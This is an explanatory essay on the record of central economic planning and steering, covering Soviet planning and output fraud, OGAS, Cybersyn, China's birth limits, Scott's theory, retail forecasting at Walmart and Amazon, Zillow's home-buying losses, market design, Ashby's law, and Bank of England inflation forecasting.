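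A material balance was a ledger for one product. On one side planners listed where next year's steel would come from (production, stocks and imports), and on the other who would use it. If uses exceeded supply, they had to raise the output target or cut somebody's allocation, and either change upset other balances. Suppose a tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. To give builders 10 million more tonnes of steel, the mills need 10 million more tonnes of coal. The mines then need another million tonnes of steel, for which the mills need another million tonnes of coal, and so on, until the totals reach 11.1 million tonnes of each. Planners who stopped at the first 10 million tonnes of each would end up 1.1 million tonnes short of both. Gosplan couldn't follow every such chain through thousands of products, and its officials often told factories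 to manage with less.

Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, reviewed what historians found in the archives after the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials at every level allocated resources by intuition, precedent and common sense, and their superiors kept overriding the formal rules. Stalin meant to delegate, but his subordinates knew that he could reverse any decision, so they passed even trivial ones up to him. *The Wheels of A Command Economy* notes that plans were seldom fulfilled and that officials often amended them.

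In the debate that Mises began, Lange imagined a planning board that tried to serve consumers. Gregory and Harrison describe a Soviet regime "indifferent to calculation", whose leader wanted the largest possible surplus for investment and watched consumption mainly because he feared a workers' revolt. The Soviet record is therefore a weaker test of whether a board could plan well than people on either side of the debate tend to assume.

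Soviet planning gave factory directors a financial incentive to overstate their output. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) cites evidence that a director who missed the monthly output plan by a single percentage point lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary, and occasionally much more. A director who had made 990 of 1,000 planned tractors therefore had a strong reason to report 1,000. He needed the customers waiting for the last ten to keep quiet, and they often did because they might need the same favour from him. Russians called these fictional goods *pripiski*, or "add-ons". A milder trick was to "prolong the month" by counting some of the next month's output.

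A secret Soviet decree of July 1946 ordered a crackdown on accounting fraud, and 160 trials followed within a year. Courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people charged and sentenced four to death. But in the files that Harrison studied, party investigators confirmed only 88 cases of such fraud between 1943 and 1962. One reason for the low number is that regional party chiefs needed their factories to succeed on paper as much as the factory directors did. A Soviet statistical official said in 1989 that "the gunfire on pripiski [false additions to reported output] is concentrated on petty targets".

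False reports also make it hard to say how well the economy did. Alec Nove argued in 1956 that false reports distort the level of output but not its growth rate, as long as managers exaggerate by the same proportion every year. If true output rises from 100 to 105 and managers add 5% both times, they report 105 and then 110.25, which is still 5% growth. If they add 8% the second time, reported growth is 8%. Other economists suspected that managers exaggerated more when targets were harder, but for decades nobody had the evidence to test either view.

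The meat campaign of 1959 lends some support to the sceptics. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted his country to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised to triple its deliveries in one year, and other provinces made similar promises. Reported deliveries soared at first because farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses, and because officials counted the same meat several times as it moved between provinces and reported future deliveries as already made. The meat never reached the shops. Larionov shot himself, and in January 1961 the affair became a national scandal.

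Directors who wanted to meet their targets honestly had to break rules too. They asked for more materials than they needed, because they expected cuts, and hoarded what they got. They also relied on *tolkachi* ("pushers"), fixers who travelled to suppliers and traded favours for missing parts. This network of contacts emerged without anyone designing it, and the formal plan could hardly have worked without it. The hoarding, however, made shortages worse.

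Economists have also attributed the shortages to over-ambitious targets, planning mistakes, and factories that overspent because they expected the state to cover their losses. Some suggested that officials created shortages to collect bribes. Gregory and Harrison found clear evidence of the bailouts in the archives, but no support for the bribery theory.

Soviet planners industrialised the country fast, and by Western estimates its output grew by 5% or 6% a year in the 1950s. By the early 1980s growth had fallen to about 2%. Planning is only one possible cause. Fewer farm workers were left to move into factories, the armed forces took a large share of output, and oil prices fell in the mid-1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms then weakened the planners before markets could replace them. In *The political economy of Stalinism*, Gregory (2004) blames the system and not its leaders. That may be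 right, but the Soviet Union never had central planning without one-party rule, so its history can't show how planning would have worked under a different kind of government.

### Glushkov's computer network

Soviet leaders saw the flaws early, and first tried a decentralising reform in 1932, which they soon abandoned. In the 1950s some scientists began to hope that computers could repair planning without decentralising it. They were inspired by cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies. Soviet journalists had attacked cybernetics in Stalin's last years, and the 1954 edition of a Soviet dictionary of philosophy still listed it as a "reactionary pseudoscience". *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) describes how reformers rallied around it in the decade after Stalin's death and how it was later used to support central control.

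Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a specialist in military computing, proposed an early plan for a network of underground computer centres that would serve the armed forces in war and process economic data in peacetime. The military did not want to share its facilities with civilians, as Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*.

*The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) describes the mathematician Viktor Glushkov's proposal for an All-State Automated System, or OGAS. By 1960 some 3 million officials were trying to track the Soviet economy, and one forecast was that the job would take the entire working population within 20 years. Glushkov wanted to connect about 20,000 mainframes at factories and other sites to hundreds of regional centres and a hub in Moscow. Workers and managers would enter data that every authorised user could see, and electronic receipts would replace cash. The system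 would take 30 years, 300,000 operators and 20 billion rubles.

On 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo, the party's top committee. The two leaders whose support he expected, Leonid Brezhnev and Aleksei Kosygin, were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, pushed through a counterproposal that allowed computers at important sites but no network to link them. The Danny Reviews review of Benjamin Peters' *How Not to Network a Nation* sums up the result as "neither fully rejected nor approved".

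Peters blames competition among ministries, which feared losing power and staff to the system. A declassified CIA paper on Soviet management computers predicted that factory managers would resist too, because "tight integration leaves little room for error or obfuscation". Reynolds also doubts that the computers of the time could have handled the data.

This explains why nobody built OGAS but doesn't show whether it would have worked. The network could have compared a supplier's delivery records with the customer's receipt records, which would have exposed a director who lied alone. It wouldn't have exposed one whose customer lied too. The frauds in the archives commonly involved such collusion, so the network might have given Moscow the same false figures sooner.

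### Chile's Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president of Chile in 1970, and by the end of 1971 his government controlled about 150 companies but had few people who could run them. Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development agency, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. The standard history of what followed is Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

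Beer didn't want to forecast the economy years ahead. He wanted managers to notice trouble within a day, and to solve it at the lowest level that could. The system had four parts. A network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone-like lines, connected factories with Santiago. A program called Cyberstride looked for problems in the daily figures, a simulator called CHECO modelled the economy, and officials were to discuss the results in an operations room. Cyberstride was meant to work like this:

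1. Engineers drew a flow chart of each factory and picked about ten measures, such as stocks of raw materials and absence from work.
2. The factory sent the figures to Santiago by telex, and staff entered them into a mainframe.
3. The program turned each figure into ratios and compared them with their past values.
4. If it detected a lasting change, staff warned the factory's manager.
5. If he hadn't solved the problem within a set time, the warning went to the level above him.

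The ratios compared what a factory was doing with what it could do now and what it could do if obstacles were removed. For example, a mill might produce 60 tonnes a day but be able to produce 80 with its present equipment and 100 with better supplies and some investment. Its productivity would be 60/80, or 0.75, and its overall performance 60/100, or 0.6. Officials could see from the gap between the two how much of the problem lay outside the manager's control.

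The hard part was to tell a lasting change from a bad day. Cyberstride used a statistical method that updated the odds with each new figure. Suppose that after one day of high absence the program puts the chance of a lasting change at 10%. If the change is lasting, the next day's figure will also be high with a probability of 90%, and if it was a bad day, with a probability of 5%. After a second high figure, the chance of a lasting change is

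(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 67%

After a third bad day it is 97%. With a threshold of 90%, the manager would get an alert on the third day, but not after a single bad day.

The telex network came first and proved the most useful. In October 1972 truck owners who opposed Allende went on strike, joined by many shopkeepers and professionals. The government used the telexes to find out which roads were open, where food and fuel were running short, and which trucks it could still use. The network carried some 2,000 messages a day, and officials kept supplies moving to Santiago with about 200 trucks. Beer later wrote that a minister had told him the government would have fallen one night that month without these tools, though neither man was a neutral witness. The strike ended in November, apparently because Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet, but the telexes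 seem to have helped the government hold out until then.

The rest of the system did much less. Officials never based policy on the simulator. Most people remember the operations room, with its seven futuristic swivel chairs, but designers had to draw many of the charts on its screens by hand. According to Medina, about 27% of the nationalised enterprises were taking part to some degree by May 1973. Warnings could also arrive late. The manager of a cement works noticed that he was about to run out of coal, travelled to the mine and solved the problem, then received a warning about a possible coal shortage several days later. This fits Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

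A military coup overthrew Allende in September 1973, and the new regime abandoned Cybersyn. By then Chile had runaway inflation, price controls, a large deficit, a hostile Congress and little access to American credit, none of which a dashboard for factory managers could have fixed. Cybersyn never directed production, so its history can't show that it would have succeeded or that planning failed. Its history supports one modest claim fairly well, that fast messages help a government improvise in an emergency.

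### China's birth limits

China's leaders had a population forecast from Song Jian, a missile scientist and expert in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as rockets. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh reports in *Just One Child* (2008) that Song learned on a 1978 trip to Europe how engineers there were applying the theory to population. The European work drew on *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that predicted collapse if population and industry kept growing.

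A population projection starts with the number of people of each age and sex. For each year, the program makes everyone a year older, removes the expected deaths, and adds births by multiplying the number of women of each age by the birth rate at that age. Such forecasts are good for a few decades because most of the future mothers have already been born. Song's group projected a century ahead and treated the birth rate as something planners could set.

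The group calculated that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Three children means about 1.4 daughters who survive to have children themselves, so four generations would multiply a population of nearly a billion by 1.4⁴, or 3.8. With one child per woman, the population would peak at about 1.05 billion around 2004. The arithmetic was sound, but the group had no good reason to think that women would keep having three children for a hundred years, or that the government could make them have one.

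Greenhalgh argues that the computer curves impressed leaders who had little other evidence, because China's social scientists had hardly any computing power. Critics at the time included Liang Zhongtang, a largely self-taught scholar who knew village life. He warned that a one-child rule would hurt peasants who relied on children for labour and support in old age, and proposed letting couples have two children, spaced well apart.

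In September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party published an open letter that asked its members to have only one child. Local officials enforced the limit with fines, dismissals, compulsory sterilisation and forced abortion, and in 1983 doctors performed more than 20 million sterilisations. Many peasants resisted, and from 1984 most provinces let rural couples whose first child was a girl have a second child. Other parents hid births or aborted girls. By the 2010 census there were about 118 newborn boys for every 100 girls.

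The table gives approximate fertility, meaning the number of children a woman would have if the year's birth rates held throughout her life.

| Year | Children per woman | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 5.8 | Birth-planning campaign beginning |
| 1979 | 2.7 | "Later, longer, fewer" campaign |
| 1990 | 2.3 | One child, with exceptions |
| 2000 | 1.6 | One child, with exceptions |
| 2020 | 1.3 | Two children |
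| 2025 | 1.0 | Three children |

China's fertility fell by 4.2 children per woman between 1970 and 2000. Nearly three-quarters of that fall, 3.1 children, came before the 1980 open letter that launched the one-child policy, so the policy can't have caused most of it. The government's claim that the policy prevented 400 million births assumes that earlier high birth rates would have continued, when they would probably have fallen anyway. The sociologists Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai made this argument in 2015, and pointed to countries such as Thailand, where fertility fell from over five children per woman to about two by 1990 without such limits.

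The early fall in fertility doesn't show that steering was useless, because "Later, longer, fewer" was also a state campaign. It pressed people to marry late, space their children and stop at two, and officials often used force. The demographer Daniel Goodkind argued in 2017 that China's birth restrictions since 1970 had prevented several hundred million births, but other demographers disputed his method. They disagree about how many children Chinese parents would have had without any campaign, which a census can't measure.

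China's government allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021. Births rose to about 18 million in 2016 and then fell every year until 2023. They recovered slightly to 9.54 million in 2024, but the National Bureau of Statistics reported 7.92 million for 2025, when deaths exceeded births by 3.39 million. Couples registered a fifth fewer marriages in 2024 than in 2023. Housing, schooling and long working hours discourage couples from having children, and there are fewer women in their twenties, partly because of the earlier birth limits. South Korea never had a one-child rule, and its fertility was even lower in 2024, at about 0.75.

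Chinese officials could therefore reduce births, with great harm to women, when most parents were already choosing smaller families. They have had very little success in raising births, because a government can forbid people to have more children far more easily than it can make them want more.

### *Seeing Like a State*

In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott (1998) offers a general explanation of why ambitious state plans go wrong. He starts from what officials need to know to collect taxes, recruit soldiers and prevent revolts. Early states knew very little about their subjects, so officials simplified society until they could read it from the centre. They gave people permanent surnames, standardised weights and measures, and registered who owned which land. Scott calls this making a society legible. He accepts that it is an ordinary tool of government, which also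 makes public health measures and relief for the poor possible.

A state's simplified picture of society can change the society itself. A village might give families plots for the main growing season, open the same land to everyone's animals after the harvest, and redistribute the plots every seven years. A land register records only one owner, and whoever the official writes down becomes the legal owner. French officials once taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, which was a fair guide to size. In an early case of Goodhart's law, peasants then built houses with fewer openings, and Scott thinks their health suffered for more than a century.

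Scott argues that officials leave out *mētis*, a Greek word he uses for knowledge gained only through practical experience. It overlaps with tacit knowledge and with Hayek's knowledge of time and place. His best evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers nearly stop production by following the official rules exactly. Every formal scheme depends on informal practices that it can't create, and the Soviet fixers are a good example.

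Ignoring practical knowledge makes plans fail, but Scott thinks a full disaster requires four conditions together:

- officials have made society legible
- the planners hold what he calls a high-modernist faith that science can redesign the whole of life
- an authoritarian state is willing to impose the design by force
- civil society is too weak to resist

*Authoritarian High Modernism*, a chapter of the same book, lists only three conditions because it combines the first two.

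Tanzania is one of Scott's main cases. Between 1973 and 1976 President Julius Nyerere's government moved some five million rural people into planned villages, where it hoped to provide schools, clinics and clean water. Many ended up on poor soil, or too far from their fields to keep pests and animals off the crops. Crowding spread cholera and livestock disease. Many peasants ran away, smuggled goods or worked as slowly as they could, and Scott thinks the damage would have been worse if the state had been strong enough to stop them.

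All four of Scott's conditions were present in China in 1980, and people suffered greatly, but births stayed low, as the leadership wanted. Scott notes that collective farming served Stalin's purposes by giving the state control of the grain and the countryside, even though the farms performed poorly. His theory explains suffering better than it explains whether planners reach their own targets. Allende's Chile also fits the theory, because it lacked some of the conditions. Chileans could strike, and the opposition had a majority in Congress, so the government couldn't have forced a grand design on the country even if Beer had offered one.

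### Replies to Scott

The economist Brad DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, praises Scott's book but complains that its central argument is Hayek's and that a casual reader would never know this. He suspects that Scott distanced himself from Hayek to avoid looking like an advocate of free markets.

Scott holds that large-scale capitalism flattens local differences just as states do, except that for capitalists "simplification must pay". DeLong calls this charge against markets "undemonstrated" at best. He argues that people buy tasteless supermarket tomatoes because they are cheap, and that a firm that ignores its workers' skills loses business to one that uses them. He seems right that companies differ from ministries in this way, since Tanzanian peasants couldn't take their business elsewhere. But he also concludes that planned social engineering is overwhelmingly likely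 to fail, which goes further than Scott's book. Scott wrote that he was "emphatically not making a blanket case" against bureaucratic planning.

In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, the blogger Scott Alexander complains that critics of expert planning always discuss the same three failures: Soviet collective farms, the planned city of Brasília, and Robert Moses's road building in New York. He suggests adding compulsory vaccination, the desegregation of American schools and the interstate highways. Experts or officials imposed all of these on people who objected, sometimes in huge numbers, but he thinks most readers would call them good decisions.

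These examples are good evidence that top-down plans can work, but weaker evidence against the book, because they all took place in countries with elections, courts and organised opponents. The highways even support the book's argument about resistance. Protesters in many American cities fought the routes, and the government moved some of the roads into areas with less political influence.

Alexander's stronger point is that local knowledge can be wrong. In his earlier *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, he observes that the wise farmer who knows better than the expert resembles the parent who refuses a vaccine, and that the book gives no rule for telling them apart. He also cites a statistical formula for diagnosing psychosis that beat experienced doctors. Doctors who had the formula and could overrule it still did worse than the formula alone. It may matter that a diagnosis can be checked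 against what happens later, whereas a farmer overruled by the ministry may never get the chance to show that he was right.

The eradication of smallpox shows that a central plan and local knowledge can work together. The World Health Organization began its intensified campaign in 1967, aiming to vaccinate nearly everyone in the affected countries. Where vaccine was scarce, field workers instead asked villagers where the cases were and vaccinated the people around each one. This took far fewer doses, and the campaign's leaders adopted it widely. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

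### Selection and comparison

A writer who studies only disasters can learn what they have in common, but not how often the same conditions end well. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 large state plans met all four of Scott's conditions, and that 20 of these ended in disaster while none of the other 800 did. Scott would be right that disasters need all four conditions, yet a government that met them would still have avoided disaster nine times out of ten. Nobody has listed real plans this way, so the real proportion is unknown. Slate Star Codex mentions Japan after 1868, whose rulers quickly remade the country from above and, by most accounts, succeeded.

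Scott also wrote a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American agency that built dams and brought electricity to a poor region from the 1930s, but he cut it to shorten the book. He called the agency the "granddaddy" of regional development projects. The chapter would have been a useful comparison because the agency combined a high-modernist plan with a democratic government.

Politics and knowledge are hard to separate in all of these histories. China's leaders could have heard Liang's objections but chose other advice. Officials in Riazan knew how much meat there was. Hayek's argument explains failures in which nobody at the centre could have known the facts, but many of the worst failures involved people who knew the facts and were afraid, ambitious or indifferent.

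East and West Germany began with similar people and industries, but by 1989 an East German worker produced perhaps a third to a half as much as a West German one. This gap is strong evidence against the East German system as a whole but weaker evidence against planning in particular, because East Germany also had a dictatorship, paid heavy reparations to the Soviet Union, and lost millions of people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall.

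Yicheng, a county in China's Shanxi province, offers a better comparison. In 1985 officials let Liang try his proposal there, and couples could have two children if they married late and waited several years between births. Between the censuses of 1982 and 2000, the county's population grew by about 21% and China's by about 25%. One rural county can't represent all of China, and its officials still enforced late marriage and spacing. But the looser rule didn't produce the surge in births that the stricter national rule was supposed to prevent.

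## Firms, designed markets and central banks

Defenders of planning can cite better records than Moscow's or Beijing's, and their favourite example is Walmart. In 1987 the company began linking its stores by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where managers could see each store's sales of every item. By 1991 it had Retail Link, a network that generated each store's orders automatically and gave suppliers the same live data. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, managers at headquarters decided which products each store would stock and in what quantities.

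A program can restock shelves with little forecasting. Suppose a store sells 20 towels a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and a delivery takes three days. The store will sell about 60 towels while it waits. Over three days the standard deviation is 5 × √3, or 8.7, because good and bad days partly cancel. A common rule adds a reserve of 1.65 times that, or 14 towels, which is enough about 95% of the time. The program therefore orders more towels when the stock falls to 60 + 14 = 74. The rule doesn't depend on why people buy towels. If sales rise, the stock reaches 74 sooner and the program orders earlier.

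### The argument from Walmart

Phillips and Rozworski think that companies like Walmart refute Mises and Hayek. In a 2019 Jacobin article quoted by Econlib, they wrote that planning millions of products, using plenty of information other than prices, "works incredibly well". They dislike Walmart itself, and in *We're Not Defending Walmart, We're Just Intrigued* (2019), an extract from their book, they limit their admiration to its logistics.

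They contrast Walmart with Sears, an old American department store chain. From 2008 its chairman, Eddie Lampert, split Sears into some thirty units that kept separate profit accounts and had to bargain with one another. The units fought over advertising space, and Sears went bankrupt in 2018. But the company had been losing customers for years and spent very little on its shops, so the internal market doesn't fully explain the bankruptcy.

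The usual comparison of Walmart with a country is misleading because it sets a firm's sales beside a country's output, and most of the sales figure is the cost of goods that other firms made. Bourne, a free-market critic of the book, for example, puts the company at roughly the size of Switzerland or Sweden. In its 2019 financial year, Walmart's revenue was $514 billion and the goods it sold had cost it $385 billion, so its own contribution was at most $129 billion, a quarter of its revenue. Walmart plans how goods reach the shelf but leaves their production to suppliers.

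*The People's Republic of Walmart* has also drawn a reply in the tradition of Mises, *Planned Economy and Economic Planning*, which rejects the idea that such firms show a planned economy is viable. Walmart has outside prices, which Rothbard argued a firm that owned everything would lack. Walmart can also fail. It entered Germany in 1997 and left in 2006, selling 85 stores and taking a loss of about $1 billion. Kmart, which ran similar shops in America, went bankrupt in 2002. Shoppers in both countries went elsewhere. Walmart's planning is well known partly because the company survived.

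Phillips and Rozworski are right that Walmart's headquarters supplies thousands of stores without an internal market in which they bid against one another for towels. A central office can therefore handle that many local facts. Frase, in *Could Walmart Be a Model for a Socialist Future?*, asks why the state shouldn't then nationalise the company. A nationalised Walmart would probably keep its shelves full while other firms went on setting prices around it, but it would be harder to close if it stopped keeping them full.

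### How well retailers forecast

In the M5 forecasting contest of 2020, more than 5,000 teams predicted four weeks of sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. The winner's error was 22% lower than that of the best standard method the organisers supplied. That method was a form of exponential smoothing, the technique in the Mrs. Fields patent, and only 7.5% of the teams beat it.

Amazon has to buy stock before anyone orders it, so it needs to know how wrong a forecast might be as well as the most likely demand. Suppose running out of a toy costs $3 in lost profit per customer and each unsold toy costs $1. The best order is the quantity that will meet demand three times out of four, since 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. In 2022 Amazon researchers reported that a program trained to place orders directly had cut stock by about 12% in a trial, with no detectable loss of revenue.

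Amazon's longer-range plans, such as those for warehouses, which commit a company for years, did worse. It roughly doubled its warehouse network during the first two years of the pandemic, when people were shopping from home. In April 2022 it estimated that spare capacity had cost it about $2 billion in one quarter.

### Who decides inside the firm

Information technology has helped big retailers grow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. But their growth alone doesn't show who makes the decisions in big retailers.

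In a 2014 study of American and European manufacturing firms, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that plant managers had more autonomy where software gave them better information, and less where company networks made it easier to consult headquarters. AI could increase or reduce managers' autonomy, because the same program can advise them or replace their judgement. Philippe Aghion and colleagues later found that in the industries the 2008 crisis hit hardest, firms that had delegated more to plant managers did better than centralised ones. Centralised firms may therefore do worse when conditions change suddenly.

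There is little evidence on AI itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had a model run a small shop. The shop failed to make a profit, but much stronger models exist now. They leave it to future research to test whether firms centralise their decisions after adopting AI.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018. It made sellers quick offers based on its own price forecasts, then repaired and resold the houses. On an earnings call in November 2021, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the plan required accurate forecasts of house prices three to six months ahead (Zillow Group, 2021). Zillow had aimed to finish within 2% of breaking even on each house.

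Zillow missed its target by a wide margin. The houses it sold that summer went for about $387,000 on average, so the target allowed a gain or loss of about $7,700 a house. At that price, the spring's results amounted to a gain of $22,000 a house, and the company expected to lose $19,000 to $27,000 a house by the end of the year. It had also bought homes far faster than it could sell them, buying 9,680 in the third quarter and selling 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, closed the home-buying business and announced that it would cut a quarter of its staff. The division lost $881 million over the year.

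Barton blamed the unpredictability of prices. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," he said, according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). He declined to treat the pandemic as a one-off, because he expected other disruptions to follow. A shortage of builders made things worse by keeping houses in stock longer. Journalists also reported that managers had raised offers that year to catch up with a rival, Opendoor. American house prices rose by nearly a fifth in 2021, so Zillow lost money in a rising market, apparently because it had expected prices to rise even faster.

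Even with better market forecasts, Zillow would still have faced sellers who knew more about their houses than it did. Suppose a program correctly estimates that a type of house is worth $400,000 on average, but half are damp and worth $380,000 and the rest are worth $420,000. If it offers $400,000 for each, owners of the good houses refuse and owners of the damp ones accept, so the buyer loses $20,000 on every purchase even though its estimate was right. Economists call this adverse selection. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) described this danger for firms like Zillow before Zillow failed, and Amit Seru, who co-wrote it, was not surprised by the failure. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it, which left plenty of room for adverse selection.

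### Designing rules

An auctioneer can let the bidders decide what the goods are worth, but still has to get the rules right. In a 2002 paper, "The Economist as Engineer", the economist Alvin Roth argued that designing a market resembles building a bridge. Simple physics explains why a suspension bridge stands, but its builder must also account for wind, soil and rust. Market designers likewise need experiments and computation to find the details that theory leaves out.

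Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver applied this to kidneys. Many patients have a relative who would donate a kidney, but their body would reject it. If Ann's brother matches Bob, and Bob's wife matches Ann, the two donors can swap recipients. The law forbids selling kidneys and no court would force a donor to keep a promise, so surgeons usually carry out all the operations in a swap at the same time. New England hospitals set up an exchange in 2004, and by 2019 American hospitals were performing more than 1,100 such transplants a year, about one in six of those from living donors. Hospitals still keep many easily matched pairs to themselves and send the hard cases to the national exchanges. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fixing such problems could raise the number of transplants by 30% to 63%.

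Small details can ruin an auction. In 1990 New Zealand sold radio licences to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid and set no minimum price. One firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. The American government had been giving licences away by lottery. In 1994, after taking advice from economists, it began selling them over many rounds, with every bid public. Bidders soon used their bids to threaten one another. The phone company US West ended some of its bids with 378, the number of a licence in Minnesota that it wanted a rival to leave alone. The government then restricted bids to set amounts. In a much more complicated auction that ended in 2017, it bought airwaves from 175 television stations for about $10 billion and sold them to phone companies and others for $19.8 billion. A program checked at each step that the remaining stations could still broadcast without interfering with one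 another.

The designer of a market decides who may take part, what counts as a bid and how bids determine the result. If a phone company finds during a spectrum auction that it needs the Chicago licence more than it thought, it can bid more and may win the licence without any official learning why. A ministry that assigned the licences itself would have to discover the change and issue a new order. Kidney exchange is closer to central planning because a computer picks the swaps, but the computer relies on what hospitals report, and a patient or surgeon can refuse a match.

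California's electricity market mixed the two approaches. From 1998 the state's big utilities had to buy most of their power in a daily market, while the law froze what most of them could charge households. Dry weather then cut the supply from dams, and few companies had built new power stations. The average wholesale price rose from about $30 per megawatt-hour in 1999 to more than $300 in December 2000. Most households still paid the frozen price, so the higher wholesale price gave them no reason to use less. The state suffered rolling blackouts in 2001, and its largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy that April.

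Generators made the shortage worse by holding back power. Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak attributed 59% of the increase in electricity spending between the summers of 1999 and 2000 to this kind of market power. Some traders sent power out of California and sold it back to avoid a price cap. The crisis ended in mid-2001, after the state had signed long-term contracts and federal regulators had imposed price limits across the western states. Defenders and critics of planning can both cite this case, because the market's design let sellers exploit a shortage and barred the price rise that would have eased it.

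### Ashby's law

Walmart's reorder rule steers by feedback. A feedback controller compares the result with the target and corrects the difference, so it can deal with disturbances nobody foresaw. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out a limit on such control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). If a regulator faces D different disturbances and has R different responses, it can't reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R.

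Suppose a workshop may be anywhere from 0 to 11 degrees too cold, in whole degrees, and the heater has four settings that add 0, 3, 6 or 9 degrees. With the best setting each time, the room ends up 0, 1 or 2 degrees too cold. No heater with four settings could reduce the twelve possible disturbances to fewer than three outcomes, because twelve divided by four is three. A heater with twelve settings could hit the target every time. This limit assumes that, at any one setting, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Insulating the walls avoids the limit by stopping some of the disturbances from reaching the room.

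This is the law of requisite variety. A planner needs only enough responses for the disturbances that move her target further than she can tolerate, so if two degrees doesn't matter, four settings are enough. A government therefore doesn't have to be as complex as the society it governs, though people sometimes read the law that way. The planner also needs fewer responses of her own if local managers can respond for themselves. But a planner with one lever and two targets usually can't meet both. When energy prices jump, for example, a central bank that raises interest rates to hold down inflation also slows an economy that is already slowing.

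### The effect of a delay

Feedback can also make things worse if it comes late. Let x(t) be the deviation from the target in period t, and let the controller correct a fraction k of the deviation it sees. If its information is one period old, the deviation follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

The table starts with a shock of 8 to a system that was on target. The last column shows a controller with up-to-date information, for which x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t).

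| Period | k = 0.5, one period late | k = 1.2, one period late | k = 1.2, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | −1.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | −11.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −2 | −9.3 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 10.3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | −8.1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | −20.4 | 0 |

With k = 0.5 the deviations die out, and with k = 1.2 they grow. In period 2 the system with k = 1.2 is close to the target, but the correction is still based on the deviation of 8 in period 1, and this pushes the system to −11.2. Without the delay, k = 1.2 works very well.

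The swings die out only if k is below 1. Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0, whose two roots multiply to k. When k is above ¼, the roots are complex numbers of equal size, so each has size √k. The swings therefore change by a factor of about √k per period, which is 0.71 for k = 0.5 and 1.10 for k = 1.2. Without the delay, x would shrink to zero for any k between 0 and 2.

A planner whose information is late can correct more gently, get faster data, or act on a forecast of where the system is now. She also needs a measurable target that the people she controls can't easily fake, such as one based on till receipts rather than the output reports of Soviet factories. Finally, her mistakes must be reversible for corrections to work. Chinese officials could not undo a sterilisation, whereas Walmart can mark down surplus towels the next week.

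### Inflation targeting

The Bank of England has set policy to meet an inflation target since 1992, and the target is now 2%. Statisticians outside the Bank measure inflation every month, and the Bank can reverse a change in interest rates at its next meeting. But a rate change can take a year or two to have its full effect. Bernanke (2024) explains in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* that policymakers therefore have to act on a view of where the economy is going. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, wrote this review at the Bank's request after inflation had far exceeded its forecasts. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of inflation forecasts one year ahead, with large misses given extra weight.

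| Period | Bank of England | European Central Bank | Bank of Canada | Outside forecasters of UK inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–19 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Early 2020 to early 2021 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 | 4.60 | 4.99 | 3.07 | 4.67 |

Forecasters missed the surge in inflation that followed the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank's one-year forecasts from 2019 to 2023 were still more accurate than assuming that inflation would stay where it was. The Bank's forecasts were wrong by 2.39 percentage points on average, against 3.09 for that assumption. Three years ahead, a basic statistical model did slightly better than the Bank.

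The Bank of England raised its interest rate from 0.1% to 5.25% between December 2021 and August 2023. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022 and was back at 2% by May 2024. This is some evidence that a central bank can still steer inflation after a badly wrong forecast, although energy prices also fell and would have brought inflation down anyway. The wider record is also mixed. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that had adopted inflation targets with thirteen that hadn't. Inflation improved more in the targeting countries, but it had been worse there to begin with, and once Ball and Sheridan allowed for that, targeting seemed to make no difference.

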